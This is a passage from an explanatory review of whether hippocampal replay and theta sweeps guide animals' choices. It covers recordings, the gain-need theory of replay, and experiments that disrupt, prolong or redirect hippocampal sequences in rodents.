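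Supporters of the planning view reply that replaying an arm might remind a rat to look elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues tested this with the previous goal, which was the arm their rats replayed most and no longer held any milk. If the reply were right, a rat should have been less likely to visit that arm on trials when it had just replayed it. Instead, replay of the previous goal was equally likely before visits to that arm and before visits to any other. Rats that replayed it more during a block of trials also did not visit it consistently less in that block.

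The timing also did not fit the idea that replay reminds rats not to return to the old goal. After the goal moved, the rats' preference for the old one disappeared within a few trials. Replay of the old goal peaked several trials after the milk there had stopped, and stayed high while the rats found and exploited at least two new goals, long after they had stopped going back.

Dividing the trials by type of arm also tests whether replay draws rats towards good arms and puts them off bad ones, two effects that could cancel out when all replays are pooled. If replay worked this way, replay of the current goal should have encouraged visits, and replay of the previous goal should have discouraged them. Gillespie and colleagues found neither effect.

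This evidence has two limitations. A rat searching more or less at random would visit the previous goal on only about one trial in eight, so a mild deterrent would be hard to detect. A wasted trip is also far less unpleasant than a shock, and rats may consider dangerous options more carefully than empty ones.

Other brain areas might also respond only to certain replays. If they used replay of the coming arm and ignored the more common replay of old goals, counting all replays in the hippocampus could miss the effect. Gillespie and colleagues knew of no evidence that the brain sorts replay in this way, although they mention a report that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex coordinate more closely during replay of the coming route. Such sorting would not explain choices that followed no replay of the chosen arm, which the rat would have had to make by other means.

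The reply also has a conceptual limit. A rat might replay an empty arm, reject it and then do what it would have done anyway. The replay would not have guided the choice, even if one could call the process deliberation, because a different replay would have led to the same turn.

### Replay that updates values for later

Replay could also change what a rat expects from a place, and so affect later choices without predicting the next one. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) developed this idea into an influential theory, which *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) explains and extends.

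In the theory, an animal keeps an estimate of the value of each action, meaning the total reward it expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less. Each replayed step updates one of these estimates, using the reward for that step and the estimated value of wherever it leads. The animal can't update everything at once, so it should start with the updates that will most improve its behaviour from where it is now. Mattar and Daw showed that the benefit of an update is the product of two quantities:

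benefit = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the animal would act at a place after the update. Need is how much the animal can expect to be at that place in future, with sooner visits counting for more:

Need(x) = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(at x after i steps)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rat values the left arm at 0.9 and the right at 0.5, and turns left 90% of the time. The food then disappears from the left arm, and one update lowers that arm's value to 0.1, so the rat now turns left only 10% of the time. With the corrected values, its new behaviour is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46 on average, and its old behaviour is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The Gain is the difference, 0.32, and the benefit of the update is Gain multiplied by Need. If the rat is at the junction and about to choose, Need is at least 1, so the benefit is at least 0.32. If it is somewhere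 else and Need is only 0.1, the benefit is 0.032.

According to *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations of previous navigation sequences*, Need favours places ahead of the animal, while Gain favours places behind it after a surprising outcome. The theory therefore predicts mostly forward replay before a run and reverse replay after one. Some evidence is consistent with this prediction. Pfeiffer describes an experiment by Ambrose and colleagues in which larger rewards led to more reverse replay but not more forward replay. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, after the reward at one end of a familiar track increased, reverse replay there became about four times as frequent.

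The theory explains Gillespie's result less easily. Once the rat in the example has lowered the value of the left arm, repeating the update changes nothing and so has zero Gain. The rat might need several replays if each adjusted the value only slightly, but the Gain should shrink as its behaviour improved. Gillespie's rats stopped favouring the old goal within a few trials, yet kept replaying it through later blocks. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay probably did not produce the value changes that drove behaviour, though they allow that it might update values that contribute only partly to a decision.

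Antonov and Dayan point out another limitation. Mattar and Daw assumed that the animal already knows its environment, so replay in their model can only help it exploit what it knows. An animal that is uncertain may do better by trying an option that looks slightly worse.

Antonov and Dayan illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out 51% of the time. The other has an unknown rate, which the player expects to be 50% on average. The known machine is better if the player ignores what could be learned from trying the other. But if every possible rate for the unknown machine is equally likely and the player has two turns, it is better to try the unknown machine first. It pays out half the time on the first turn. If it does, the player's estimate of its rate rises to two thirds, and it is worth playing again. Otherwise the player can switch to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5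 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.51, or about 1.09 payouts, compared with 1.02 from playing the known machine twice.

Antonov and Dayan extend Gain and Need to include what the animal might learn on the way, so that it can use replay to plan exploration. Their paper contains simulations and predictions, not new recordings, but it suggests another possible reason why Gillespie's rats replayed neglected arms. During a search, the milk could still be in an arm the rat hasn't visited since the goal moved, but not in one it has just found empty. Replaying neglected arms might therefore help the rat decide where to look.

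Exploratory planning doesn't account for replay of the previous goal, which was a poor place to look because, within a session, the goal normally moved only to arms that had not already been the goal. Exploratory planning would also be expected to affect choices, but replaying an arm did not make Gillespie's rats any more likely to visit it.

A memory account can explain reward's effect on replay without value updating. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, reactivation favors rewarded places, which could keep an old goal in replay long after the rat had stopped going there. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* raises the possibility that replay depends more on surprise about a reward than on the reward itself, and notes that most tasks don't separate the two. Gillespie's task partly separates them. By the fifth reward in the same arm,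 the milk should no longer have been a surprise, but replay of that arm was still increasing.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay strengthens memories that the rat later uses for planning, perhaps through theta sweeps. If so, changing a replay could change a choice many trials later. Comparing each replay with the next turn would not reveal this delayed effect.

### People choosing between familiar paths

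Wimmer and colleagues looked for both functions in 24 people. Participants moved between two imaginary worlds, each with two paths. Each path was a sequence of three pictures that ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points, which drifted over time. Each world had two starting screens, with different symbols that led to the same two paths. A participant who had just earned a lot from one screen could repeat the choice if that screen came up again. If the other screen came up, they had to work out which symbol led to the same path.

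The researchers measured magnetic fields outside the head and trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity for each picture. Before a choice, pictures on the same path tended to reactivate in order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This pattern was stronger when the starting screen had changed, which is when planning would help most. Participants remembered the paths correctly about 95% of the time, so the increase did not depend on inexperience.

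The increase was similar for the chosen and rejected paths, as the planners' reply predicts, so the choice could not be predicted from the replayed path. But people made only one decision, at the start, and could have solved the task without going through each path. Replay might therefore have accompanied the planning without contributing to it.

After participants saw their points, they replayed paths from the other world more if they hadn't visited it much recently. When this replay was strong and the other world came up next, their choices there followed the estimated values more consistently. This resembles the delayed influence Gillespie and colleagues propose, in which replay maintains a memory for later use. But attention could have both strengthened the replay and made the next choice more consistent.

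The comparison with rats is limited because magnetic recordings can't pick out individual place cells and can't easily locate activity as deep as the hippocampus. Wimmer and colleagues found signs of hippocampal involvement when the sequences began, but no overall increase in activity at ripple frequencies.

### A link that appears while preferences change

Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, recorded six rats as they changed a long-standing preference. Both sides of a T-maze first gave sugar water for four seconds. For the next five days, one side gave it for two seconds, and the rats came to prefer the other. The poorer side then gave it for eight seconds, making it the better one.

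The rats went through a day or two with no clear preference before they settled on the side with the new, larger reward. Tong and colleagues compared three days for each rat: the last day of the old preference, the day just before the new preference appeared, and the first day of the new preference. They used replay at the start of the maze, between trials, to predict which way the rat would go next.

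On the day without a clear preference, the predictions were right on 65.7% of 70 trials. They were right on 50.6% of 81 trials under the old preference and 53.1% of 64 trials under the new one, both close to chance. Replay did not reflect the previous choice on any of these days.

For comparison, Tong and colleagues also looked at four rats that took longer to change their preference. These rats experienced the larger reward on their first day with the new rewards but did not prefer it the next day. Replay predicted only 44.1% of their 34 choices. The link between replay and choice therefore seems to depend on more than the change in reward, though 34 trials is a small sample.

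The result on the day without a preference is unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided P = 0.0057). It is less clear that this day differed from the others. Even if every trial is treated as independent, a simple comparison of the percentages gives a two-sided P-value of about 0.06 against the old-preference day and 0.14 against the new-preference day. Another measure provides some evidence of a difference. Pairs of cells for the side with the new reward fired together more before trips to that side, and this effect was significantly stronger on the day without a preference than on the old-preference day.

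A rat with no stable preference may favor one side on one trial and the other side on the next. If that temporary preference affected both its replay and its turn, replay would predict the choice without guiding it. Once the rat settled on one side, its choices would vary less, and the link between replay and choice would be harder to detect. Replay could therefore have the same role on all three days, even if the link were easier to detect on some days than on others.

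### Whether the stage of learning matters

In Tong's study, as in Singer and colleagues', the link between replay and choice was clearest while the rats were learning. Gillespie's rats had already learned their task. One possible explanation is that rats use replay to choose while they are learning, and later use it mainly to maintain memories.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues proposed a switch between planning and consolidation that depends on task demands and arousal, so it could happen at any stage of learning. This fits the human results better, since replay before a choice increased in people who knew the paths well but had to apply that knowledge from a different starting point. Gillespie's rats also had to find something out in every search phase, yet replay did not predict where they looked. The stage of learning therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may matter whether the animal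 is working out how a task or its rewards have changed, or only finding the latest goal in a familiar routine.

Gillespie and colleagues offer an explanation in which replay always serves to store memories. While a rat is learning, each replay can noticeably improve its memory of the maze, and a better memory leads to better choices. Replay would therefore be more closely related to the next choice early in training. In a trained rat, the same replay would add little that the rat could use on the next trial.

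Most of the evidence for an effect of training comes from comparing different rats in different mazes, with different measures of replay. A better test would follow the same rats through Gillespie's task from their first day to mastery. If replay contributes to each decision only while a rat is learning, the arm it replays should predict its next visit early in training, even among arms with the same history of rewards and visits. If replay only improves memory, more replay should lead to better choices overall, but the arm in the latest replay should not predict the next visit among arms with the same history.

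## Experiments that disrupt ripples or theta timing

Recordings can't show what a rat would have done without a replay, so several groups have interrupted hippocampal sequences in awake animals and counted the mistakes that followed. Most used ripples to trigger the interruption, because a computer can detect a ripple from the voltage within a few tens of milliseconds, without working out which path the cells represent.

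### Cutting a ripple short

In closed-loop disruption, a computer monitors the hippocampus and triggers stimulation as soon as it detects a ripple. *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues, 2012) used this method on rats learning a maze. The computer filtered signals from five or six recording sites in CA1 to isolate fast oscillations. It registered a ripple when these rose four to six standard deviations above their average on at least two sites.

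The computer then sent a single 0.2-millisecond electrical pulse into the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres that connects the left and right hippocampi. The pulse made many hippocampal cells fire together and then fall silent for about 100 milliseconds. This ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start.

A pulse like this might impair a rat even if it doesn't interrupt a ripple, so Jadhav and colleagues gave control rats the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after detecting each ripple. These rats kept their ripples but received as many pulses as the others, in similar situations, and lost a similar amount of hippocampal activity.

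A pulse during a ripple might also change the connections between cells in a way that a later pulse would not. To check, the researchers measured the response in CA1 to a test pulse sent every ten seconds while the rats rested, before and after running the maze. The response did not change.

### Choices that depend on the last arm visited

Like Singer's rats, these rats had to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track, returning to the centre after each visit. On inbound runs, which start in an outer arm, a rat can choose correctly if it knows where it is, because the correct move is always to the centre. On outbound runs, which start in the centre, it must also remember which outer arm it visited last, because the correct move is to the other one.

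Six rats had their ripples disrupted, four received the delayed pulses and four had no implants. Over eight days, the disrupted rats made more outbound errors than the others. All six learned the outbound rule more slowly than all eight controls and were still less accurate on the last two days. There are 3,003 ways to pick six rats out of 14, so the groups would rarely separate this completely by chance. On inbound runs, the disrupted rats learned as quickly as the controls and ended up as accurate.

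The pulses did not seem to damage the rats' map of the track. The correlation between a cell's place fields in the day's two sessions averaged 0.80 in disrupted rats and 0.81 in controls. Cells with overlapping fields also fired together during ripples in later rest periods, as they normally do. Damage to the hippocampus slows learning of both rules, so inbound learning seems to depend on something in the hippocampus other than awake ripples.

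The outbound errors could mean that the rats were slow to learn the rule, or that they knew it but could not apply it on a particular run. Jadhav and colleagues think ripples contribute to both learning and applying the rule. Their best evidence on applying it comes from three control rats that had already practised for eight days. When the researchers disrupted these rats' ripples for two extra days, their performance declined.

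The sample is small, and the experiment still doesn't isolate replay just before a choice. The computer interrupted ripples both at the end of an outer arm, where the rat had just arrived, and at the end of the centre arm, before it set off. This could have caused errors by weakening the rat's memory of which arm to avoid next time, or by stopping it from considering the routes ahead.

### Making ripples longer

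Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) tried to improve memory by prolonging ripples. They used optogenetics, which involves making neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then controlling their firing with light. When a computer detected a ripple, it lit up CA1 for 100 milliseconds, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. In control sessions, the same light came 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after the ripple.

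The rats learned the same alternation rule on an M-shaped maze, with a 20-second wait before each outbound run. Prolonging their ripples made outbound choices more accurate than delayed light or no light did, and the rats took fewer sessions to reach 80% correct. Inbound choices did not change. Brief, intense light later cut ripples short in five of the rats, and their outbound choices got worse. This agrees with Jadhav's result, though the method of interrupting the ripples was different.

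An improvement in memory is harder to dismiss as a side effect than an impairment, because stimulation that merely upset the hippocampus should not help a rat remember. The cells that joined the prolonged ripples tended to have place fields in the outer arms, and cells for the same arm tended to fire together in the original and added parts of the ripple. Delayed light activated cells that carried little information about place. The light seems to have extended sequences that were already under way, and it improved memory only when there was a sequence to extend.

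However, the experimenters did not choose which arm the longer sequence represented. A longer sequence might have helped the rat compare routes or strengthened its memory of the last run.

Each rat ran two sessions a day under different conditions, and it did better in the session with prolonged ripples than in that day's other session. If longer ripples helped only by building up knowledge over many days, both sessions should have benefited about equally, so some of the effect probably arose within a session. But each session lasted 30 minutes and included many runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a prolonged ripple improved the very next choice.

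### Rats that already know the rules

Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, instead disrupted ripples only after training each rat to a set standard. They used 15 rats, five in each of three tasks. The rules stayed the same after training, but the rats had to remember new locations on each trial or day.

In the first task, all eight arms of a maze contained chocolate. The experimenters opened four arms at random, one after another, and let the rat empty them. After a short delay they opened all eight, and the rat had to visit the four it had not yet visited. The trial ended if the rat returned to an emptied arm. On about a third of trials, the computer interrupted ripples throughout the trial, including while the rat was choosing. The rats completed 68% of these trials without an error, compared with 73% of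 trials with delayed pulses and 72% of trials with no pulses.

In the second task, the same four of the eight arms contained food on all 25 trials within a day, and the set changed daily. In the last ten trials, rats needed an average of 4.42 visits to collect the four rewards with ripples disrupted, 4.32 with delayed pulses, and 4.43 without stimulation.

Alternation also depends on the order of visits, which these two tasks did not test. The third task tested it by having the rats learn a new order of four arms each day. By the end of a session, they made the correct move on 85% of visits with disruption, 87% with delayed pulses and 85% with no pulses.

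Deceuninck and Kloosterman also looked for signs of hesitation, but rats whose ripples were disrupted did not run more slowly or take longer over each visit. The researchers conclude that awake ripples influence neither the current choice nor memory over seconds to minutes, and propose that the ripples' effect builds up over hours or longer.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments interrupted ripples in much the same way. Deceuninck and Kloosterman stimulated the same bundle of fibres with the same kind of pulse as Jadhav and colleagues, and delivered their control pulses after a similar delay.

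The rats' training differed much more. Jadhav's and Fernandez-Ruiz's rats were still learning to alternate when the experimenters changed their ripples, whereas Deceuninck and Kloosterman's rats already knew what each task required. Their first task also resembles an outbound run, since the rat has to remember where it has been and go somewhere else. If awake ripples were always necessary for this kind of memory, disrupting them should have caused errors in that task too.

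Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest several ways to reconcile the results. Ripples might help a rat combine experience from many runs and days, which it must do to discover the alternation rule. They might help it turn the rule into a habit, because alternating on this track means repeating the turns left, left, right, right. This kind of habit depends on the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. Or ripples might support short-term memory only while a task is new, with the cortex taking over later.

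Jadhav and colleagues switched three control rats to disruption after eight days of practice, and the rats got worse within two days. This is hard to explain if ripples only help a rat learn the rule or form a habit, as the first two explanations propose. The same-day benefit of longer ripples also suggests that some effects are fairly quick. Both results fit the third explanation better, provided that a task can still count as new after a week.

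This would agree with the recordings. Singer and colleagues found a link between replay and accuracy that mostly disappeared once rats were consistently correct, and in Gillespie's study, trained rats' choice of arm didn't depend on what they had just replayed.

Other disruption experiments show that ripples can matter for learning when there is no route to choose. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) suppressed ripples after rats' training sessions, and the rats did worse on the maze task. These ripples could have helped store the memory, but they could not have taken part in a choice on the maze because the rats were not running it at the time.

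Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, used a task that did not involve places. Rabbits heard a tone, felt a puff of air on one eye half a second after it ended, and had to learn to blink before the puff. Between trials, one group saw a flash of light whenever they had a ripple. Each rabbit in this group was paired with another that saw flashes at the same times, regardless of its own hippocampal activity.

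The rabbits whose flashes followed their own ripples learned more slowly than their partners. When the flashes stopped, the two groups learned equally well. The flash did not shorten the ripple, but it set off a theta-like oscillation just after it. Learning may therefore depend on brain activity just after a ripple as well as on the ripple itself. Delayed pulses also can't be assumed to be harmless, although Jadhav's control rats did as well as rats with no implants.

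Researchers could separate the role of ripples in learning from their role in the current choice by interrupting them on randomly selected runs while rats are still learning to alternate. Deceuninck and Kloosterman recommend disrupting individual trials in this task. If a rat makes more errors on the disrupted runs than on the others, ripples help it remember or choose on that run. If it improves slowly but is equally accurate on both kinds of run, ripples help it learn.

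### Why the null result is hard to interpret

In the first of the three tasks, the rats' share of error-free trials was 5 percentage points lower when their ripples were disrupted than when they received delayed pulses. If all trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to 5 points better. This result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

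The pulses may also have come too late. A computer can detect a ripple only after it begins, and the median delay was 37 milliseconds. By then, a third of a long ripple had passed, and more than half of a shorter one. A replay that covers a metre in a tenth of a second would travel 37 centimetres in that time, which may be far enough to indicate an arm. Deceuninck and Kloosterman reply that their laboratory had earlier found an effect despite similar delays. When it disrupted ripples after learning, rats remembered highly rewarded places less well.

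That earlier work partly makes up for the lack of a positive control, a task in which the same pulses did impair these rats. Without one, it is hard to be sure that the disruption was thorough enough to matter. Deceuninck and Kloosterman acknowledge this, but point out that the computer detected most ripples and that ripple power dropped sharply after each pulse.

The rats may also have compensated by producing more ripples to replace those they lost. In the third task, the computer detected 0.58 ripples per second of rest on the maze in disrupted sessions and 0.46 in sessions with delayed pulses. But the rate in disrupted sessions was not significantly higher than in sessions without stimulation, so the evidence for compensation is weak.

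More fundamentally, replay can occur without a ripple. Widloski and Foster (2025, *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*) reanalysed recordings from three rats that looked for chocolate in an arena with movable barriers. As in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, the rats alternated between a fixed Home well and wells chosen at random. Earlier researchers had usually searched for replay only during ripples or bursts of firing, but Widloski and Foster looked for any smooth decoded path that lasted at least a tenth of a second while the rat was still. They tested each path against shuffled place fields.

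About 20% of the replays that occurred while the rats were drinking came with neither a ripple nor a burst. These lasted around 270 milliseconds on average. The decoder used overlapping 80-millisecond windows, which tend to make any path look smoother, but 27 of the 37 sessions had significantly more of these replays than data with shuffled place fields. The rats were almost motionless, so the paths were probably not theta sweeps.

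A system that disrupts activity only when it detects a ripple would leave replays without ripples intact. These replays were more common at a random well, just before the rat had to find its way Home, than at the Home well. Ripple disruption may therefore miss some replays when planning would be most useful. Widloski and Foster also report that replays without ripples came closer to the moment when the rat set off, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.3).

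When ripples accompanied replay, they tended to occur as the decoded path crossed certain parts of the arena, regardless of where the rat was. These parts changed when the experimenters moved the barriers. Disrupting ripples could therefore remove replay of some places more than others. The disruption might also not begin until the decoded path has covered part of a route.

Ripple disruption leaves theta sweeps intact, so the rats could have used those instead. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that sweeps may keep locations in mind briefly. A pulse during theta also has little lasting effect on sweeps. Drieu and Zugaro describe an experiment in which a single pulse to the same bundle of fibres reset the theta rhythm, but the relation between place cells' timing in the theta cycle and the rat's position stayed the same.

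These problems apply much less to the experiments that found an effect. If the pulses missed some replays, for example, Jadhav and colleagues would have underestimated how much replay matters for outbound choices.

### Disrupting theta

Theta sweeps are harder to interrupt one at a time because a new one can begin with every theta cycle. Researchers have instead disturbed the theta rhythm or the inputs that help set the order in which the cells fire.

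Etter, van der Veldt and colleagues (2023), in *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval*, targeted the medial septum in mice. This region sets the pace of theta in the hippocampus. They made inhibitory neurons there respond to red light, then flickered the light at irregular intervals. This reduced theta power to about a third of its usual level but did not change the rate, strength or length of ripples. Flickering the light steadily, eight times a second, made theta stronger.

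The researchers also measured activity in CA1 with a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active. While the light flickered irregularly, cells still responded to particular places or to the time since the mouse had left the reward, so position could still be read from their activity. But the mice did worse on tests in which they had to retrieve a memory.

One explanation is that retrieval depends on something other than this position information. Another is that the rest of the brain needs the theta rhythm to use that information. A neuron that receives input from the hippocampus may respond only if several cells fire in the right order or at the right moment, whereas a decoder can combine activity over a longer period.

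The experiment cannot show what happened to the sweeps, because the fluorescent signal changes too slowly to reveal the order in which cells fire within one theta cycle. Scrambling the rhythm probably disturbed that order too, but place fields can stay the same either way. The medial septum also sends signals to other parts of the brain, so the memory problems may have begun partly outside the hippocampus.

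Liu, Todorova and colleagues (2023), in *Associative and predictive hippocampal codes support memory-guided behaviors*, came closer to testing the order of firing alone. They used optogenetics to disturb the input from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. Place cells no longer fired in their usual sequences, but cells that normally fired together still did. Afterwards, groups of cells reactivated together but did not replay the sequences.

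The animals could still do tasks that required them to associate things, such as a place and a reward, but they had difficulty when they had to learn how one place leads to another. If the light had impaired the hippocampus generally, they should have done worse on both kinds of task. Liu and colleagues conclude that neurons firing together support associations, while neurons firing in sequence support predictions.

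The result also supports the idea that sweeps during a run help to form the connections needed for later replay. But disturbing the input removed the order from both sweeps and replay, so the learning problem could have come from missing sweeps, missing replay or both. And an animal that has never learned how two places connect will choose badly even if it doesn't normally consult a sequence when choosing.

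### Removing all the paths at once

A computer-triggered pulse stops a ripple whether the cells represent the left arm of the maze, the right arm or a box the rat left an hour ago. The pulse also disrupts anything else the ripple was doing, such as strengthening connections between cells or coordinating the hippocampus with the cortex. Disrupting theta has even broader effects, because the rhythm influences when cells fire throughout each run.

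A drop in accuracy can therefore show that a rat needs ripples or theta without showing that it uses the decoded path. Suppose the path has no effect on the turn, as in the common-cause world described earlier. Suppose also that ripples help the rat remember the goal, and that without them it forgets the goal on 40% of trials and guesses. Its success rate would still fall from 95% to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

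In the chain world, where the path guides the turn, the success rate would fall from about 79% to 50%. The rat makes more mistakes in both worlds, so researchers can't tell which world they are in from the size of the drop unless they already know how much a real rat depends on its memory.

The direction of the errors would be more useful evidence, but removing every path gives no reason to expect more left turns than right. Testing whether the content of the paths guides choice requires changing which arm the hippocampus represents, for instance by stimulating cells chosen for their place fields.

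## Experiments that change particular hippocampal content

Altering individual hippocampal sequences as they occur would come closer than any other test to showing whether decoded paths guide choice. For example, when a rat stops at the junction of a T-maze, its hippocampus may begin a sequence that decodes as a path into the left arm. On half of such trials, chosen at random, an experimenter would alter that sequence and leave all other activity alone. If the path guides the choice, the rat's turns should differ between altered and unaltered trials, in the direction the path predicts.

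As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. But researchers have made selected place cells fire, disrupted replay of one maze but not another, and trained rats to control what their hippocampus represents.

### Erasing a path or replacing it

Erasing a left-arm path would lower left turns from 86% to 50% in the chain world described earlier, but leave them at 86% in the common-cause world. However, erasing a path might also confuse the rat, and a completely confused rat would turn left 50% of the time in either world.

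Replacing the left-arm path with a right-arm path avoids this problem. In the chain world, left turns would drop to 14%, whereas confusion alone could not reduce them below 50% unless confused rats favoured the right.

Replacement is much harder, because the experimenter has to make the right cells fire in the right order within about a tenth of a second. Rats often produce paths into both arms during one pause, so an easier design is to erase only the left-arm paths on some trials and only the right-arm paths on others, using the same amount of light. Both treatments should confuse the rat equally, so a difference in its turns between them would be hard to explain unless the content of the paths affected its choices.

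The test can succeed even if the rat does not follow the decoded path. Hungry rats that replay the water arm may be considering and rejecting it. If so, blocking those replays should send them to the water more often. Researchers would have to predict in advance whether blocking a replay will make the rat choose that arm more or less often, perhaps from which way it usually turns after each kind of path.

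### Decoding fast enough to intervene

An experiment can alter a decoded path only if a computer detects the path before it ends. *RealtimeDecoder* (Chu, Coulter and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that does this. While the rat explores, the software stores the shape of each spike on the electrodes along with the rat's position. For each later spike, it finds stored spikes with similar shapes and tallies where the rat was when they occurred. It combines these tallies across electrodes, adds an assumption about how the represented position moves, and updates its estimate of that position every six milliseconds. Because it matches spikes by shape, it can use spikes that researchers could not confidently assign to a single cell.

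The median computing delay is under 50 milliseconds, which is short enough to interrupt the later part of a 200-millisecond replay. A theta sweep is harder to interrupt because the part ahead of the rat lasts only about 60 milliseconds. The sweep may be over by the time the computer has collected enough spikes to recognise a left-arm sweep and finished its calculation.

Predicting the next sweep might get around this problem. If sweeps alternate reliably between the arms, a computer that has just detected a right-arm sweep could prepare to disrupt the following cycle, although it would sometimes disrupt the wrong cycle.

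### Making place cells fire in the wrong place

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) selected place cells by their place fields and made them fire. Head-fixed mice ran on a wheel through a virtual corridor two metres long. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone near the far end, stay there for three seconds and lick at least three times. The trial ended if it licked more than ten times elsewhere.

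The researchers used a fluorescent protein to see when each cell was active and optogenetics to make chosen cells fire. At the start of each session, they recorded about 600 cells and worked out where each one fired. They chose cells with place fields in the reward zone, cells with place fields near the start of the corridor, or cells with no place field. For ten minutes, each time the mouse passed the middle of the corridor, they stimulated the chosen group for one second.

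When reward-zone cells were stimulated with light, the mice licked more in the middle of the corridor, well before the reward zone (12 sessions, eight mice, P = 0.0098). On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded to the light.

Stimulating start-zone cells did not make the mice lick early. Seven mice had sessions of both kinds, and comparing them gave a P-value of 0.016, which is possible in a two-sided test of this type only if all seven mice differ in the same direction. Stimulating cells without place fields did not affect licking either, even though more cells responded in those sessions, so the licking was not a reaction to extra hippocampal activity in general.

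Start-zone stimulation made the mice overshoot the reward zone more often than they did in sessions with reward-zone stimulation. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were tracking how far they had run, and that the stimulation set this estimate back.

These results are good evidence that a place signal can drive behaviour, and that the behaviour depends on which place the cells represent. But the signal seems to have affected the mice's sense of where they were, rather than where they might go. The mice licked on the spot, as if they had already arrived at the reward zone, whereas a mouse that treated reward-zone firing as a plan should have kept running until it got there.

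The stimulation did not activate the cells in the order of a path either. To reach enough cells, Robinson and colleagues divided them into five clusters by their location in the brain tissue. They lit each cluster in turn for 100 milliseconds, then repeated the sequence. This order was convenient for the laser and unrelated to the order of the place fields. The whole pattern lasted about as long as eight theta cycles, far longer than a sweep and longer than most replays. Because the corridor had no fork, the mice never chose between routes.

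A few hippocampal cells fire at a reward wherever it is, and the researchers could not completely separate these from reward-zone place cells. They estimate that only one or two of the cells that responded in each session were of this kind, which is a small share of 15 but perhaps not a negligible one.

The stimulation also had effects that outlasted it. Over successive trials, the mice began to slow down before they reached the point where the light came on, apparently because they had learned to expect something there. Many place fields also moved, including those of cells the researchers had not targeted. The fields were concentrated around the reward zone before stimulation and in the middle of the corridor afterwards. Mice that had received reward-zone stimulation also licked less in the real reward zone. Repeating the same stimulation on every trial may therefore change the animal's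 hippocampal map during the experiment.

### Disrupting the replay of one maze

Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, took the opposite approach and removed particular content. Their rats learned where food was hidden on two "cheeseboards", large boards full of holes. While the rats rested, a computer decoded which board bursts of hippocampal activity represented, and used light to disrupt replay of board A but not board B.

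*Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory* (Gridchyn, 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the details for four rats and 21 sessions. Each day the food was in a new hole on each board, and the rats usually ran straight to it by the second or third attempt. They then rested for four hours, with the disruption running throughout, and afterwards spent three minutes on each board with no food.

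On 18 of the 21 days, the rats spent more of those three minutes near the correct hole on board B than on board A. If each day were a coin toss, a result at least this favourable to B would occur about once in 1,300 times. The days are not fully independent, since they come from four animals, but the other measures also favoured board B. When the food returned, the rats took a more direct first route to it on board B than on board A on 16 days.

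The rats did worse on board A than on board B only on the first run with food, and even then they did better on board A than on their first attempt that day. The place cells' map of board A was less stable than their map of board B when the rats came back from resting, but the original map returned once the rats had relearned the location. In *The librarian of memory* (2020), IST Austria's account of the work, lead researcher Jozsef Csicsvari concludes that the disruption prevented the rats from retrieving the memory but did not erase it.

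This experiment addresses a problem with disrupting ripples regardless of their content. Stress, tissue damage or tiredness from four hours of light should have impaired the rats on both boards, but they were impaired on only one, so the content of the disrupted activity must have mattered.

The computer disrupted every burst unless it decoded board B with high confidence, so it also disrupted many bursts whose content was uncertain. Some of these were probably replays of board B, and disrupting them would have made the difference between the boards smaller. The light silenced some cells, but it also suppressed inhibitory neurons, and many of the cells that those neurons normally restrain fired more. The disrupted bursts therefore contained jumbled activity in which cells for board A no longer stood out.

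The timing matters more for the question of choice, because the researchers disrupted replay during a long rest, often hours before the rat next looked for food. They also distinguished only between two boards, not between two routes on the same board. The result strongly supports the memory-maintenance account's prediction that replay of a place helps a rat remember it later. It does not show whether a rat at a junction uses the path its hippocampus has just represented.

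Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that paired activity during sleep with reward instead of removing it. Whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep, the experimenters stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that produces a sense of reward. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place field. This intervention, too, changed what the animal had learned before it faced any decision. Robinson and colleagues also point out that the stimulation would have rewarded any brain activity that coincided with the cell's firing.

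### Rewarding rats for what their hippocampus represents

In neurofeedback, an experimenter detects a pattern of activity as it happens and rewards the animal for producing it. The animal's own brain generates these patterns, so they are more likely to be natural than patterns produced by stimulating cells.

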